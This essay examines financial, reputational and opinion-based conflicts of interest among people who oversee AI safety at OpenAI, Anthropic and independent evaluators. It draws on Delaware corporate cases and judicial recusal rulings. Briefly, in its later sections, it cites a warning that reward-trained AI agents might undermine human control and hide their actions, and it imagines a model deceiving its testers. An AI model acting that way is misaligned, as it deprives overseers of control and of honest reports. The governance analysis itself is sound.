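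The board sold Trados in 2005 for $60 million. According to the judge's opinion in *In re Trados Incorporated Shareholder Litigation* (Laster, 2013), managers received $7.8 million under a plan that rewarded them for achieving a sale, the preferred stockholders received the remaining $52.2 million, and the common stockholders received nothing. The common stockholders could have gained only if the company had kept operating and become more valuable.

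Three of the seven directors owed loyalty both to Trados and to a venture capital fund. Such a director has no conflict while the interests of the two align. When those interests diverge, she still owes full loyalty to each, and Delaware law offers no "safe harbor" for a person in that position. Laster found that all three had a conflict, as did two managers and one other director, so the defendants had to prove that the sale was entirely fair.

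They succeeded, as Berger (2013) reported in *Delaware Court of Chancery Upholds Trados Transaction as Entirely Fair*. Laster criticised how the board had handled the sale, but found that the common stock had been worth nothing beforehand, so its owners had lost nothing. A director can have a serious conflict and still make a decision that harms nobody. Establishing this took a five-day trial, and the finding came eight years after the sale. A finding eight years later that an AI model's overseers had been conflicted would not help the people the model had harmed.

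The mission-only rule is supposed to align the two duties of directors who sit on both of OpenAI's boards when they make safety decisions. Some directors also run other companies, and the rule does not change the separate duty of loyalty they owe to those companies' stockholders.

### When an institution gets the money

An overseer may gain nothing personally and still want an institution she serves to do well. The U.S. Supreme Court considered this in *Ward v. Village of Monroeville* (Brennan, 1972), a successor to *Tumey*, the case of the mayor who was paid to convict. In *Ward*, the mayor of a small Ohio village convicted a man of two traffic offences and fined him $50 for each. The mayor kept none of the money, but he was responsible for the village's finances, and according to the Fines and Fees Justice Center, almost half of its funds came from fines and fees imposed in his court.

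Justice William Brennan held that the driver had not had an impartial judge. The village argued that the driver could have had a completely new trial in another court, but Brennan thought he was entitled to a neutral judge the first time. It also did not matter that the fines paid for public services.

In *Dugan v. Ohio* (1928), by contrast, the Supreme Court had accepted a mayor who also acted as a judge. He was one of five members of a city commission, and a city manager handled most executive business, so his connection with the city's finances was too remote to tempt him. After *Ward*, the important question is whether the judge is responsible for a budget that depends heavily on his own decisions.

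*Liljeberg v. Health Services Acquisition Corp.* (1988) concerned a ruling by Robert Collins, a federal judge in Louisiana, on who owned a corporation that held permission to build a hospital. Collins was also a trustee of Loyola University, which was negotiating to sell land for the hospital to John Liljeberg, one of the parties. The sale would be worth millions of dollars to Loyola, but only if Liljeberg won. Collins ruled for Liljeberg in 1982.

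Collins had attended trustees' meetings that discussed the land, but said he had forgotten about it by the time of the trial. He was reminded of it about a week after his ruling and told neither side. The losing side found out months later. The Supreme Court upheld the decision to set his judgment aside by five votes to four. The majority reasoned that an observer would expect a trustee to know about such a large deal and could not tell that he had forgotten it. The dissenters thought a judge could hardly appear biased by something he did not remember.

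The law firm Schlam Stone & Dolan (2003) describes how an appeals court later applied the same idea to shares. A judge must withdraw if a reasonable person would conclude that he knew of his stake in a party and heard the case anyway. Overseers of AI companies would be wise to keep a written register of their interests and those of the institutions they serve, and to check it before each decision.

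### Directors whose companies deal with OpenAI

OpenAI's directors include several people whose companies buy from it or invest in the industry. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that campaigned against OpenAI's restructuring, listed such ties for six of the Foundation's ten directors in September 2026, before Christiano joined. All six were also directors of the public benefit corporation (PBC).

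| Director | Outside interest | Connection with OpenAI or its market |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Investments in Helion Energy, Retro Biosciences and others | Both have deals with OpenAI |
| Bret Taylor, chair of both boards | Chief executive of Sierra | Sierra builds chatbots with OpenAI's models |
| Adam D'Angelo | Chief executive of Quora | Quora's chatbot service, Poe, is a major customer |
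| Adebayo Ogunlesi | Global Infrastructure Partners | The firm is a partner in a $30 billion fund for AI data centres |
| David Vélez | Chief executive of Nubank | Customer |
| Robin Vince | Chief executive of BNY | Customer |

The coalition's report does not include replies from the directors. *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) described Vélez and Vince as the kind of directors a company recruits before a stock market listing. Taylor said the company appointed them because both had used technology to reshape financial services, and their experience would matter as OpenAI served more businesses.

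A customer does not always gain from a hasty release. BNY might like a better model a month earlier, but as a large bank it would also be an obvious target if the model helped criminals break into computer systems. Its purchases from OpenAI are unlikely to make much difference to its profits. Sierra and Poe depend more on the quality of the models they sell access to, although Poe also offers models from OpenAI's rivals. An investor in data centres has a more consistent interest in the growth of AI. Under *Orman*, a judge would want to know how much each business stood to gain and what that was worth to the director, neither of which can be learned from the list of names and companies.

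Most of the six have no vote on the Safety and Security Committee (SSC). D'Angelo was the only one of them on the committee when OpenAI announced its members in September 2024, so his business ties are the most relevant to release decisions. The others can influence safety less directly, as members of the boards that oversee the committee and run the business.

Some larger holdings became public in *Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's turn from charity to business. Reuters' *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026) describes a document that Musk's lawyer showed the court in May 2026. It listed the value, at the end of 2025, of Altman's stakes in nine companies that had done business with OpenAI. These stakes included $1.7 billion in Helion, which is trying to build a fusion power plant; $633 million in the payments company Stripe; and $258 million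 in Retro Biosciences.

Altman testified that in late 2022 he asked OpenAI's board to explore working with Helion and vouched for it as a good deal. He said he did not sign the companies' 2024 agreement and was "recused from it on both sides." He left Helion's board in March 2026, while the two companies were discussing a larger deal. Altman owns no OpenAI shares directly. He denied Musk's claims, and KTVU's *Live updates* reported that an advisory jury sided with OpenAI and the judge dismissed the case.

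Altman runs OpenAI, so he is not a safety overseer, but he sits on the Foundation board that oversees the company's safety. His stakes show how much the two legal rules differ. The same document valued his holding in the chip maker Cerebras at $3.2 million. That is less than 0.1% of the $4 billion fortune Forbes estimated for him, while his Helion stake would be about 40% of it. A court applying *Orman* would focus on Helion and probably ignore Cerebras. A federal judge with either holding would have to withdraw from a case involving that company.

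Recusal works well enough for a single contract, since Altman can let others negotiate with Helion. But OpenAI may buy more electricity as it grows, and nobody could run the company while staying out of every decision that affects its growth. An overseer who owned a large part of one of OpenAI's suppliers would have a similar problem, because even if she withdrew from a purchase, she would still have to help decide on the releases that created the need for it.

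The campaign website *OpenAI Report Card* also names D'Angelo and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, as shareholders in Cerebras. It doesn't give the size of D'Angelo's stake or include a reply from him. It puts OpenAI's contract with Cerebras at $20 billion, while Reuters reported a $10 billion computing deal between them. Either contract could matter a great deal to Cerebras, but its importance to D'Angelo would depend on how many shares he owned. Brockman is a manager and has far more at stake in OpenAI itself. Based on the figure in The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *OpenAI president discloses his stake in the company is worth $30B* (2026), a 1% change in OpenAI's value would be worth about $300 million to him.

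### Anthropic's trustees

The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) would pass the judges' test for shares in the company they oversee, since they own none. They also take no share of its profits and are "compensated only for their time and service", according to Anthropic's announcement of Ben Bernanke's appointment. If a trustee votes for caution and Anthropic's share price falls 10%, she therefore loses no money directly.

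Payment for service is usually acceptable in Delaware too. One of General Cigar's directors was going to join the board of the merged company, and Chandler held that the prospect of ordinary director's fees did not disqualify him. The amount could still matter, because a fee that made up a third of a trustee's income would be harder to give up than one that covered her travel and a few weeks' work.

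Anthropic's promise covers its own equity. Amazon and Alphabet both own parts of Anthropic, so a trustee with a large holding in either would have an indirect stake. A trustee could also have one if their employer hoped for a donation from Anthropic or held its shares in an endowment. Christopher Stubbs works at Harvard and Bernanke at the Brookings Institution, a think tank, but neither job is evidence of a conflict. The judges' rule would generally exclude shares in such an endowment, because it does not treat an office in an educational or charitable organisation as a financial interest in the securities the organisation owns. This is reasonable when an institution has thousands of investments and the trustee does not manage them. A large gift from Anthropic to the institution would be more like Loyola's land deal.

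### The OpenAI Foundation's shares and warrant

The OpenAI Foundation has by far the largest financial stake of any body connected to an AI safety committee. In the October 2025 restructuring, it received 26% of OpenAI's public benefit corporation, worth about $130 billion. In March 2026, OpenAI raised another $122 billion, which brought its valuation to $852 billion. If the new investors received only newly issued shares, the earlier owners' shares were worth the remaining $730 billion. The Foundation's 26% of that is about $190 billion, or 22.3% of the enlarged company, as Not For Private Gain calculated.

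If a cautious decision by the SSC lowered OpenAI's value by 1%, the Foundation would lose about $1.9 billion on paper. In March, the Foundation had announced plans to spend at least $1 billion over the following year, so the loss would be nearly twice that minimum.

This comparison makes the loss look more serious than it is, because the Foundation would still have about $188 billion and could easily pay the grants. The long-run reduction in its giving is a more useful measure. American law requires private foundations to spend about 5% of their assets a year. The OpenAI Foundation does not have to, but at that rate it would spend about $9.5 billion a year, and a 1% fall would reduce this by $95 million, which could still pay for a good deal of medical research. But the share price might recover as soon as the company released the model.

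A safety failure could also cost the Foundation money, so its shares give it some reason to be careful. But a shareholder cannot lose more than the shares are worth. Suppose that releasing a model immediately, instead of testing it for three more months, would add 2% to OpenAI's value but also add a 1% chance of a disaster that destroyed the company. The Foundation would gain $3.8 billion from the early release, against an expected loss of $1.9 billion, so on financial grounds it should release the model. If the disaster also did $5 trillion of damage to everyone else, their expected loss would be $50 billion. These figures are invented, but a shareholder's financial stake leaves out most of the harm whenever a disaster would cost other people much more than it cost the company.

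The Foundation also has a warrant for additional shares. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) explains that the Foundation will receive an undisclosed number of them if the PBC's share price rises at least tenfold within fifteen years, which would require average growth of about 16.6% a year over the whole period. The coalition worried that the warrant would encourage speed where the public might need caution, and could bias the SSC's decisions about releasing models.

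The warrant pays the Foundation nothing unless the share price grows tenfold by 2040, so the temptation to avoid delaying a launch depends on the date. In 2026, a three-month delay hardly changes the chance of reaching that target. But if the shares were at nine and a half times their original price in the last year, a delay might cost the Foundation the entire payment. By then the models will probably be much more capable, so the temptation would be greatest when a mistake could do the most harm. Outsiders cannot tell how large the temptation would be without knowing how many shares the warrant covers.

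OpenAI's supporters can answer that this money is for charity. No director of the Foundation may keep it, and the Foundation has committed $25 billion to curing diseases and making society more resilient to AI. If its purpose is to ensure that AI benefits humanity, more money and safer models both serve that purpose. On this view, unlike the venture capitalists in *Trados*, its directors do not have to choose between two groups with different interests.

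*Ward* is the best response to this argument. Monroeville's fines also went to a public purpose, and the mayor was not entitled to keep them. The Supreme Court objected because he was responsible for the budget the fines supported. The Foundation's directors are responsible for its assets in much the same way, and every SSC member in late 2025 was one of those directors. Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano serve only on the Foundation's board, so they have no duty to the PBC's investors, but they do have a duty to look after the Foundation's $190 billion.

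The federal exception for securities owned by a charity would probably not help a judge in their position, because Section 455 separately requires judges to withdraw if they have, even as a fiduciary, any other interest that the outcome could substantially affect. Unlike most charities, which spread their investments, the Foundation depends overwhelmingly on one company for its wealth.

The mission-only rule is a better answer for OpenAI than the appeal to charity. Because the Foundation is a stockholder, the rule appears to exclude the Foundation's investment gains. An SSC member could not properly approve a release on the grounds that it would make the Foundation richer. But she might tell herself that the money would cure diseases, which serves the mission. The committee should explicitly reject that argument, because otherwise the charitable purpose could justify almost any profitable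 release.

Kolter testified in May 2026 that the SSC had formally requested a delay twice, that its requests for more information had delayed other models, and that it had met no pushback. This is some evidence against the idea that the Foundation's stake has made the committee unwilling to act. But the testimony does not show how long the delays lasted or how much they cost, so it is hard to say how the members would respond if billions of dollars depended on their decision.

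The Foundation could reduce the conflict by gradually selling its shares and buying other investments. It would keep its power to appoint the PBC's directors, which comes from a separate class of stock, but it would be less able to protect them from removal. Other stockholders can remove PBC directors with a two-thirds vote, up to a third of the board in any twelve months. If each share has one vote and the Foundation keeps 22.3%, its opponents need about 86% of the remaining shares. If it sold everything, they would need only 67%. Selling would also give up future gains that could have gone to charity. The Foundation could sell part of its stake and keep enough to protect the directors, but it would still have a large interest in the share price.

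### Evaluators paid by donors who own AI shares

Evaluators who refuse money from AI companies have to find it elsewhere. METR said in 2025 that it had taken no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although the companies had given it free model access and computing credits. Most nonprofits of this kind rely on donations, and some of the wealthiest people interested in AI safety became rich from technology companies or invested early in AI.

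Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021 and is also a prominent donor to AI safety work. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and the main source of Open Philanthropy's money, invested in the same round. He has said he later moved his Anthropic stake into a nonprofit vehicle. A donor who does this can no longer profit personally, but the charity that receives the shares still has more to spend when their price rises.

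Suppose an evaluator has an annual budget of $20 million, including $8 million from one donor. The donor owns $2 billion of stock in a company the evaluator tests. If a damning report lowers the share price by 5%, the donor loses $100 million, more than twelve years of grants. The donor has not asked for a favourable report and may never mention the loss, but the evaluator's director knows that the grant is up for renewal in March, much as Bernbach knew who would decide on his consulting contract.

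The risk that donors with AI shares will influence the evaluators they fund is easy to exaggerate. People who pay for safety testing usually want to know about dangers, and a donor who wanted to protect a share price could simply not fund any tests. Such a donor might be angrier about a report that missed a serious problem than about one that found it. Other sources of funding have drawbacks too. A company that pays for its own evaluation can hire a more agreeable evaluator next time, and a government funder may want its national companies to succeed. If evaluators could accept nothing from anyone with AI shares, some would have to close or go back to the companies for money.

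The size and terms of a grant matter more than whether the donor owns shares. A five-year grant that the donor cannot cancel gives him little influence in its first years, and an evaluator with twenty donors can afford to lose one. *Orman* weighs a payment against a director's personal finances, and the same approach works well here if the organisation's budget takes their place. An evaluator that gets 2% of its income from an Anthropic shareholder depends on that donor far less than one that gets 40%.

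Hoped-for donations are harder to measure. Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, most of which is presumably in Anthropic shares. AI safety groups are obvious candidates to receive some of it. An evaluator who expected a gift would benefit from a higher share price, even without owning shares or having an agreement with the company. Co-founders could reduce the problem by giving through an independent fund that did not tell them which evaluators it supported.

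The OpenAI Foundation raises the same problem, because its programme on AI resilience could pay for research into the risks of OpenAI's models. In 2025 Not For Private Gain warned that OpenAI might be biased against safety work that could reveal such risks and so cost it money. An evaluator with a Foundation grant would depend on a donor whose wealth is mostly in OpenAI and whose directors also sit on the committee that reads the test results. It would be safer for the Foundation to fund research on AI in general and leave the testing of OpenAI's models to evaluators funded by others.

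### Shares in a rival

A member of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) who owned Anthropic shares might gain when OpenAI postponed a model. If she had 1,200 shares worth about $100,000 in total, and a two-month delay at OpenAI raised their price by 3%, she would make about $3,000. This might seem a minor problem, like having a friend at a rival company, because it rewards her for being cautious.

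But a stake in a rival does not always reward caution. If OpenAI released a flawed model and lost its customers' trust, many of them might move to Anthropic, and the SSC member could profit from approving a model she should have stopped. A worse accident might lead governments to restrict the whole industry, and her shares would fall with everyone else's. The effect of Alphabet shares is even harder to predict, because Alphabet competes with Anthropic and also owns part of it. An Anthropic trustee who held them might gain or lose from a delay at Anthropic, depending on whether Alphabet gained more as a competitor than it lost as an owner.

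Section 455 has no automatic rule for shares in a party's competitor. A judge who owns them has to withdraw only if the outcome could substantially affect their value or if an informed observer would doubt her impartiality. Under *Orman*, the answer would again depend on how much the gain mattered to her. Researchers have tried to measure how ties to competitors affect drug-approval panels, where experts often have ties to several companies at once.

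A small AI safety committee could more simply forbid its members to hold shares directly in any frontier AI company. Members could keep ordinary index funds and sell any directly held shares in these companies before their first decision. The rule would also protect their decisions to delay a release. If OpenAI's managers learned that a member who had voted to halt a launch owned a large stake in Anthropic, they would have a respectable reason to ignore her, even if she was right about the danger.

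## Reputation, career and earlier positions

An overseer who owns no shares in any AI company may still feel that she owes her career to the founder of one, or hope to work there when her term ends. She may also have written that its models are safe, or that they are dangerous, and not want to be proved wrong.

Gratitude, the hope of a job and an earlier public position are all forms of reputational dependence, but some are easier to detect than others. Gratitude follows a past favour, which usually leaves a record. A hoped-for job may leave no record, because nobody has offered it yet. An earlier public position can affect an overseer who has never had any connection with the company.

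### A career owed to one family

In early 2015 listeria got into ice cream made by Blue Bell Creameries. Three people died, and the company recalled all its products, stopped production at every plant and laid off more than a third of its staff, according to the Delaware Supreme Court's *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019). A stockholder, Jack Marchand, sued the company's executives and directors without first asking the board to sue, so he had to show reason to doubt that most of the board's members were independent of Paul Kruse, the chairman and chief executive.

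The trial judge ruled out seven directors, one short of a majority, so the result depended on an eighth, a retired chief financial officer named W.J. Rankin. The law firm Paul, Weiss (2019) explains that Rankin had risen through the company over 28 years, largely thanks to Kruse's father. The Kruse family also led a campaign that raised $450,000 for a university building named after Rankin. The Delaware Supreme Court inferred that he owed the family "an important debt" and let the claim against the executives go ahead.

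Rankin had once voted to take the chairman's job away from Kruse, and the trial judge treated that vote as a sign of independence. The Supreme Court disagreed. Woodruff Sawyer, an insurance broker, quotes the court's reasoning that whether to sue someone is a different and more important decision. Similarly, an AI overseer who once delayed a model by two weeks has not shown that she would report the company's chief executive for hiding a test result.

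Rankin's benefactor was the father of Paul Kruse, who was facing the lawsuit. *Delaware Supreme Court Addresses Independence of Directors* (2019) points out that Rankin's debt was to the family and not to Paul Kruse personally. Courts are usually reluctant to count indirect friendships against a director's independence, but this exception makes sense in a family business. It could also apply to a young AI company, where a researcher whom one founder hired and promoted might still feel loyal to the other founders after that founder had left.

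*Marchand* is unusual among Delaware's rulings on independence because it arose from a danger to the public. The court also let Marchand pursue a claim that the directors had failed to oversee food safety, which Atkins and Lockwood (2019) describe in *Director Independence and Oversight Obligation in Marchand v. Barnhill* as a key risk area for the company. Directors who owe their careers to the chief executive may be slow to ask whether anyone is checking for listeria, long before they have to decide whether to sue him.

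Not every favour leaves someone as indebted as Rankin was to the Kruses, to whom he owed most of his career. In the *Zuckerberg* case, the stockholder argued that Peter Thiel, a wealthy investor, felt obliged to Mark Zuckerberg for keeping him on Facebook's board during a public scandal. According to Cleary Gottlieb, the Delaware Supreme Court found nothing in the complaint to suggest that the seat mattered to Thiel financially or personally.

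The useful measure for an AI overseer is how much of her career depended on the company or its founders. Someone who joined OpenAI from university, was promoted there over ten years and then became its overseer would be in a position fairly close to Rankin's. Paul Christiano of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) worked for the company for about four years, but much of his reputation comes from his work since then. Nasdaq's three-year exclusion of former employees would not address a debt of gratitude like Rankin's, built up over decades.

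### Appointments that come afterwards

Delaware judges usually ask what an interested person has given a director or could take away. In *Beyond Beholden* (2019), the legal scholar Da Lin argued that they overlooked the rewards a director might hope for. One example is the committee that bargained with Ronald Perelman over his purchase of M&F Worldwide. Three months after the deal closed, the committee's chairman, Paul Meister, was invited to join the board of Scientific Games, in which Perelman owned 34.2%. Meister became president of Perelman's holding company in 2014. Another committee member, Viet Dinh, joined the board of Revlon, which Perelman controlled, within a year of the deal.

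The stockholders cited Dinh's new seat in challenging his independence. The trial judge said it would be relevant only if they had evidence that someone had offered it to him, or at least discussed it with him, before the committee approved the deal. They had none, and the court accepted that he was independent. But a director can expect a reward without being promised one if she can see what happened to her predecessors.

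To find out how common such appointments were, Lin collected 88 completed deals, announced between 2000 and 2014, in which a controller bought out the other stockholders of a Delaware company. Special committees with a total of 222 supposedly independent directors had negotiated the deals. She then searched company filings, news reports and a database of directors' careers for other jobs each director had held at companies under the same controller.

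Forty-five of the directors (20.3%) had served as a director or senior executive of at least one other such company. Twenty-five of the 45 gained a new position after the buyout, and only four of those 25 also had a tie beforehand, so a search for past connections would have missed the other 21.

The pattern varied with the kind of controller:

| Controller | Number in sample | Had another tie to at least one committee member | Had another tie to at least half the committee |
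|---|---|---|---|
| All controllers | 77 | 36.4% | 26.0% |
| One person | 29 | 48.3% | 41.4% |
| One person with several public companies | 15 | 86.7% | 73.3% |
| Family | 12 | 25.0% | 8.3% |
| Widely held company | 23 | 30.4% | 21.7% |
| Investment manager | 13 | 30.8% | 15.4% |

Lin concluded that a controller's power to reward directors depends on how many companies he controls and whether he can make appointments alone. The first finding partly follows from her method, since she mostly counted jobs at public companies, and a person who controls only one has no other public board to offer. She missed many jobs at private companies, so the true number of ties is probably higher.

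It is harder to tell whether the hope of a job made anyone more lenient. Lin did not compare how hard the directors had bargained. Her sample contains only completed deals, so it excludes committees that refused an offer outright. Controllers might also reappoint directors because they have seen them do good work. The study shows that directors who agree to a deal can later get a job from the controller, which gives a director a reason to hope for one, but not how often that hope changed the price.

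Delaware's 2025 corporate law amendments may have given controlling shareholders more reason to reward cooperative directors. Independent directors can now clear most conflicted deals on their own (Bebchuk and Kastiel, 2025), so a cooperative director is more useful to a controlling shareholder than before.

### Directors who specialise in bankruptcy

Future work can come from sources other than a single controller. When a large American company cannot pay its debts, it can use Chapter 11 of the bankruptcy code to keep operating while it agrees on a plan with its creditors. Those creditors sometimes accuse the company's owner of taking money out of it before the collapse. The existing directors often have a conflict of interest, so the company appoints outsiders to investigate.

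At the shoe retailer Nine West, creditors alleged that the private equity firm Sycamore Partners had taken more than $1 billion. The company appointed two bankruptcy experts as directors, neither of whom had earlier ties to it or to Sycamore. According to *The Rise of Bankruptcy Directors* (Ellias, Kamar and Kastiel, 2022), the directors prevented the creditors from suing on their own and eventually settled the claims for about $100 million. The settlement may have been small because the claims were weak, but the creditors had objected from the start that Sycamore was behind the directors' appointment.

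Ellias and colleagues studied 454 large companies that entered Chapter 11 between 2004 and 2019. The share that claimed to have an independent director rose from 3.7% to 48.3%, and 78 companies in the sample had such directors. Unsecured creditors, who have no claim on particular assets and usually stand to lose most, recovered on average 28% of what they were owed in those cases and 37% in the others, but the difference was not statistically significant. After controlling for debt, private equity ownership and other company features, the researchers estimated that recoveries were about 20% lower when there was such a director, and this result was significant.

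Companies in worse trouble may have been more likely to appoint these directors. The researchers could not fully measure how difficult each bankruptcy was, and they acknowledged that unmeasured differences in difficulty might explain the lower recoveries.

They proposed another explanation, which they called "auditioning bias". Fifteen people in their data had held an average of 17 directorships each, nearly half of them at companies in or close to bankruptcy. Two law firms had represented 47% of the companies with one of these fifteen on the board. A director who disappointed one private equity owner might lose work from others, because the same lawyers advise many of them. She could therefore depend on what private equity owners thought of her even if she had no tie to the one she was investigating.

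*The Rise of Bankruptcy Directors and the Evolution of Corporate Governance* (2026) gives the defenders' case that bankruptcy directors bring expertise the old board often lacks and are willing to take on the work. Both sides could be right, since the experience that makes a director useful also makes her a repeat candidate.

The market for AI evaluators is similarly small. METR works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so its standing with one could affect its standing with the other. The companies also employ many people with the same skills, so a thirty-year-old evaluator may well see the company she is testing as her next employer. A trustee near the end of a long career has less to gain. Unlike bankruptcy directors, whose clients pay them, METR has said it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations.

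### When it pays to be tough

The economists Eugene Fama and Michael Jensen argued in 1983 that concern for reputation makes outside directors stricter. Directors want more board seats, and they get them by becoming known for keeping managers in check. A director who let a chief executive enrich himself would lose that reputation. The Delaware Supreme Court relied on a similar idea in *Beam* when it doubted that a director would risk her reputation for a friend.

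Lucian Bebchuk and Jesse Fried replied that the people who choose directors often do not want a strict one. Chief executives strongly influence appointments, and controlling shareholders can decide them. Outsiders also see the board's decision without knowing who argued for what. On this account, reputation prevents only flagrant misconduct.

The evidence Lin reviews is mixed. Directors who opted out of laws that protect managers from takeovers later received more board seats, and directors who ignored stockholders' proposals were more likely to lose seats elsewhere. But directors of companies caught backdating stock options, which understated the cost of executives' pay, did about as well afterwards as other directors.

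Public scrutiny may help explain the difference. In research described by CUHK Business School, independent directors of Chinese companies became more willing to confront controlling shareholders after the securities regulator sent the company a critical letter. The effect was stronger for directors with more reputation or career prospects to lose. It appeared mainly in deals outside a company's core business, where the controlling shareholder was more likely to be taking money from the other shareholders.

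Suppose an AI model has a serious flaw and an evaluator must decide whether to report it. Reporting it would cut her chance of winning a $500,000 contract from 80% to 50%, which costs her $150,000 on average. If she keeps quiet and people later discover the flaw, she will lose $2 million in future work. With a 5% chance of discovery, silence costs her $100,000 on average, so she is better off keeping quiet. If she has to publish enough evidence for other researchers to check her work, the chance of discovery might rise to 20%. Silence would then cost her $400,000 on average, and reporting the flaw would be better for her career.

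These figures are invented, but the same evaluator can behave as Fama and Jensen expected or as Bebchuk and Fried expected, depending on who can check her work and who offers her the next job. If that job is likely to come from a campaign group that wants AI development to stop, concern for her reputation could instead push her to exaggerate a weak test result.

### A prosecutor and a charity director on the bench

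A decision-maker may also want to protect the reputation she already has. In 1986, Philadelphia's district attorney, Ronald Castille, approved his staff's request to seek the death penalty against Terrance Williams, who was accused of murder. A jury convicted Williams and sentenced him to death. In 2012, a judge ordered a new sentencing hearing after finding that the trial prosecutor had suppressed evidence. The state appealed to the Pennsylvania Supreme Court, where Castille was by then chief justice. He refused to withdraw from the case and joined a unanimous decision that restored the death sentence.

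The U.S. Supreme Court set that decision aside by five votes to three in *Williams v. Pennsylvania* (2016). Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote for the majority that a judge must withdraw from a case if he had "significant, personal involvement" as a prosecutor in a critical decision in it. Kennedy reasoned that such a judge might be unable to put aside what he had learned as a prosecutor, or might want to avoid admitting a mistake. The state said Castille had merely signed off on his staff's work. Kennedy replied that the choice to seek a death sentence was Castille's, and that Castille had taken credit for such sentences when he ran for judge.

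Chief Justice John Roberts dissented, arguing that the question before the Pennsylvania court in 2014 was whether Williams could raise the suppressed evidence so late, and that Castille had decided nothing about that in 1986. The objection is reasonable, but someone's reputation can be at stake in a case even if the legal question has changed. A ruling for Williams would have implied that Castille's office had won the death sentence unfairly.

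If the SSC applied *Williams* strictly, it could hardly function. A committee that approved a model in March may have to decide in June whether to withdraw it after an accident, and every member who voted for the release would have a reason to think the release was sensible. Excluding them all would leave nobody to decide. The same members could order an urgent withdrawal, because waiting for someone else would be dangerous. But a later investigation into whether the approval was careless should go to people who did not vote for it.

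Christiano's older research raises a milder version of the problem. He helped develop a way of training AI on people's judgments that uses reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to earn rewards. A researcher might be reluctant to admit that a method he helped develop was dangerous. But in his statement on joining the board, Christiano warned that training AI agents to maximize reward might lead them to undermine human control and hide what they had done. Having worked on a general method is also a much smaller problem than having approved the model under review.

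In *Pinochet (No 2)* (1999), the House of Lords considered a judge's commitment to a cause. British police had arrested Augusto Pinochet, Chile's former dictator, at the request of a Spanish judge who wanted to try him for crimes including torture. In November 1998 the Lords ruled by three votes to two that Pinochet had no immunity. The human rights group Amnesty International had joined the case to argue against him. Lord Hoffmann, one of the majority, was an unpaid director and the chairman of a charity that Amnesty controlled, and he had not told Pinochet's lawyers.

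Five other Law Lords unanimously set the ruling aside. Nobody accused Hoffmann of actual bias, and he had no money at stake. Lord Browne-Wilkinson held that a judge is automatically disqualified if he is a director of an organisation that is closely allied with a party and promotes the same cause. He added that judges could normally sit in cases that touched on the work of charities they supported. A new panel of seven reheard the case and ruled, by six to one, that Pinochet could be extradited, but only on far fewer charges.

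Hoffmann's role mattered because he helped to run part of an organisation that was arguing the case. An SSC member who only gives money to a group that warns about AI is like a judge who donates to a human rights charity. If she chaired that group and it formally asked the SSC to stop a release, she would be in Hoffmann's position. So would a member who ran a technology lobby that was pressing for the release.

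### A general opinion and a case already decided

American agencies often both make policy and decide cases about particular companies, so courts have had to work out how much agency members may say in public. The Federal Trade Commission accused Cinderella Career and Finishing Schools of misleading advertisements, including claims about the careers its courses could lead to. A hearing examiner dismissed the charges, and the commission's staff appealed to the commissioners.

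While the appeal was pending, the commission's chairman, Paul Rand Dixon, gave a speech to newspaper executives in which he criticised papers for accepting dishonest advertisements. One of his examples was an advertisement promising that charm school would make the reader an airline hostess. Dixon later took part in the commission's decision, which went against Cinderella on some of the charges.

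In *Cinderella Career and Finishing Schools v. FTC* (1970), a federal appeals court ordered the commission to reconsider the case without its chairman, Paul Rand Dixon. The court asked whether a disinterested observer might conclude that he had "in some measure adjudged the facts as well as the law" before hearing the case. Dixon had alluded to the case in a speech without naming the school, but anyone who knew about the case would have recognised it.

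An agency member's opinions about a whole industry do not necessarily disqualify them from judging a company in it. Before *FTC v. Cement Institute* (1948), the Federal Trade Commission had told Congress and the president that a pricing system used by cement companies was illegal. The companies argued that the commission could therefore not judge them fairly. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed, because the companies could still present evidence and argue that their own conduct was lawful. Disqualifying the commissioners for their experience would also have left nobody to hear the case.

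The appeals court that decided *Cinderella* later declined to apply that test to general rules. Michael Pertschuk, another chairman of the commission, had strongly criticised television advertising aimed at children before the commission considered restricting it. In *Association of National Advertisers v. FTC* (1979), the court held that he could take part unless there was clear and convincing evidence that he had an "unalterably closed mind" on the critical questions.

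The SSC does both kinds of work. When it considers what level of dangerous ability should require extra safeguards in any model, it resembles an agency making a rule, and strong opinions are normal. When it decides whether a particular model has reached that level, *Cinderella* is the better guide, and a member should not have announced a conclusion before seeing the test results.

### Christiano's estimates and the opposite opinion

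When he joined OpenAI's board, Christiano estimated a 4% risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI within a year, and 15% within three years. He said he gave the numbers to convey his beliefs and roughly how big he thought the problem was, and that they did not come from a model that could produce precise or stable estimates.

The two figures imply that he expects the danger to grow. If the world gets through the first year, which he thinks is 96% likely, the risk over the next two years is about 11.5%, or nearly 6% a year. His main reason is that AI may soon take over AI research and speed it up dramatically while the methods for controlling AI remain weak. He also wrote that developers should slow down when necessary.

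Someone with these views could still approve a model, though a manager at OpenAI might fear that they would never approve anything. The estimates are about the future of the whole industry and do not measure how much any particular model contributes to the risk. A person who thinks there is a 15% chance of catastrophe can consistently approve a model that adds almost nothing to it. In this respect Christiano is like the commissioners in *Cement Institute*, who had condemned a pricing system but still had to find out what each company had done.

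The same standard should apply to a hypothetical SSC member who has published an estimate of 0.1% over three years and called fears of losing control a distraction. Her general opinion does not disqualify her either. But if she had said a week before the committee met that OpenAI's next model was obviously safe, she should leave that decision to others. So should Christiano if he had said that the model must never be released.

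Both would have some reputation to lose. If she voted to stop a model because it had deceived its testers, people would quote her old articles back at her. He might worry that readers would think he had exaggerated if he approved ten models in a row and nothing went wrong. But one approval without incident would not contradict his 4% estimate. A single bad test result would not disprove her estimate either, but an actual loss of control would be very strong evidence against it.

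Before the tests begin, the committee could ask both of them which results would make them vote for or against the release. A member who cannot name any result that would change her vote is close to Pertschuk's "unalterably closed mind". The question works just as well for members who have never published a number, whose opinions about AI are harder for outsiders to take into account.

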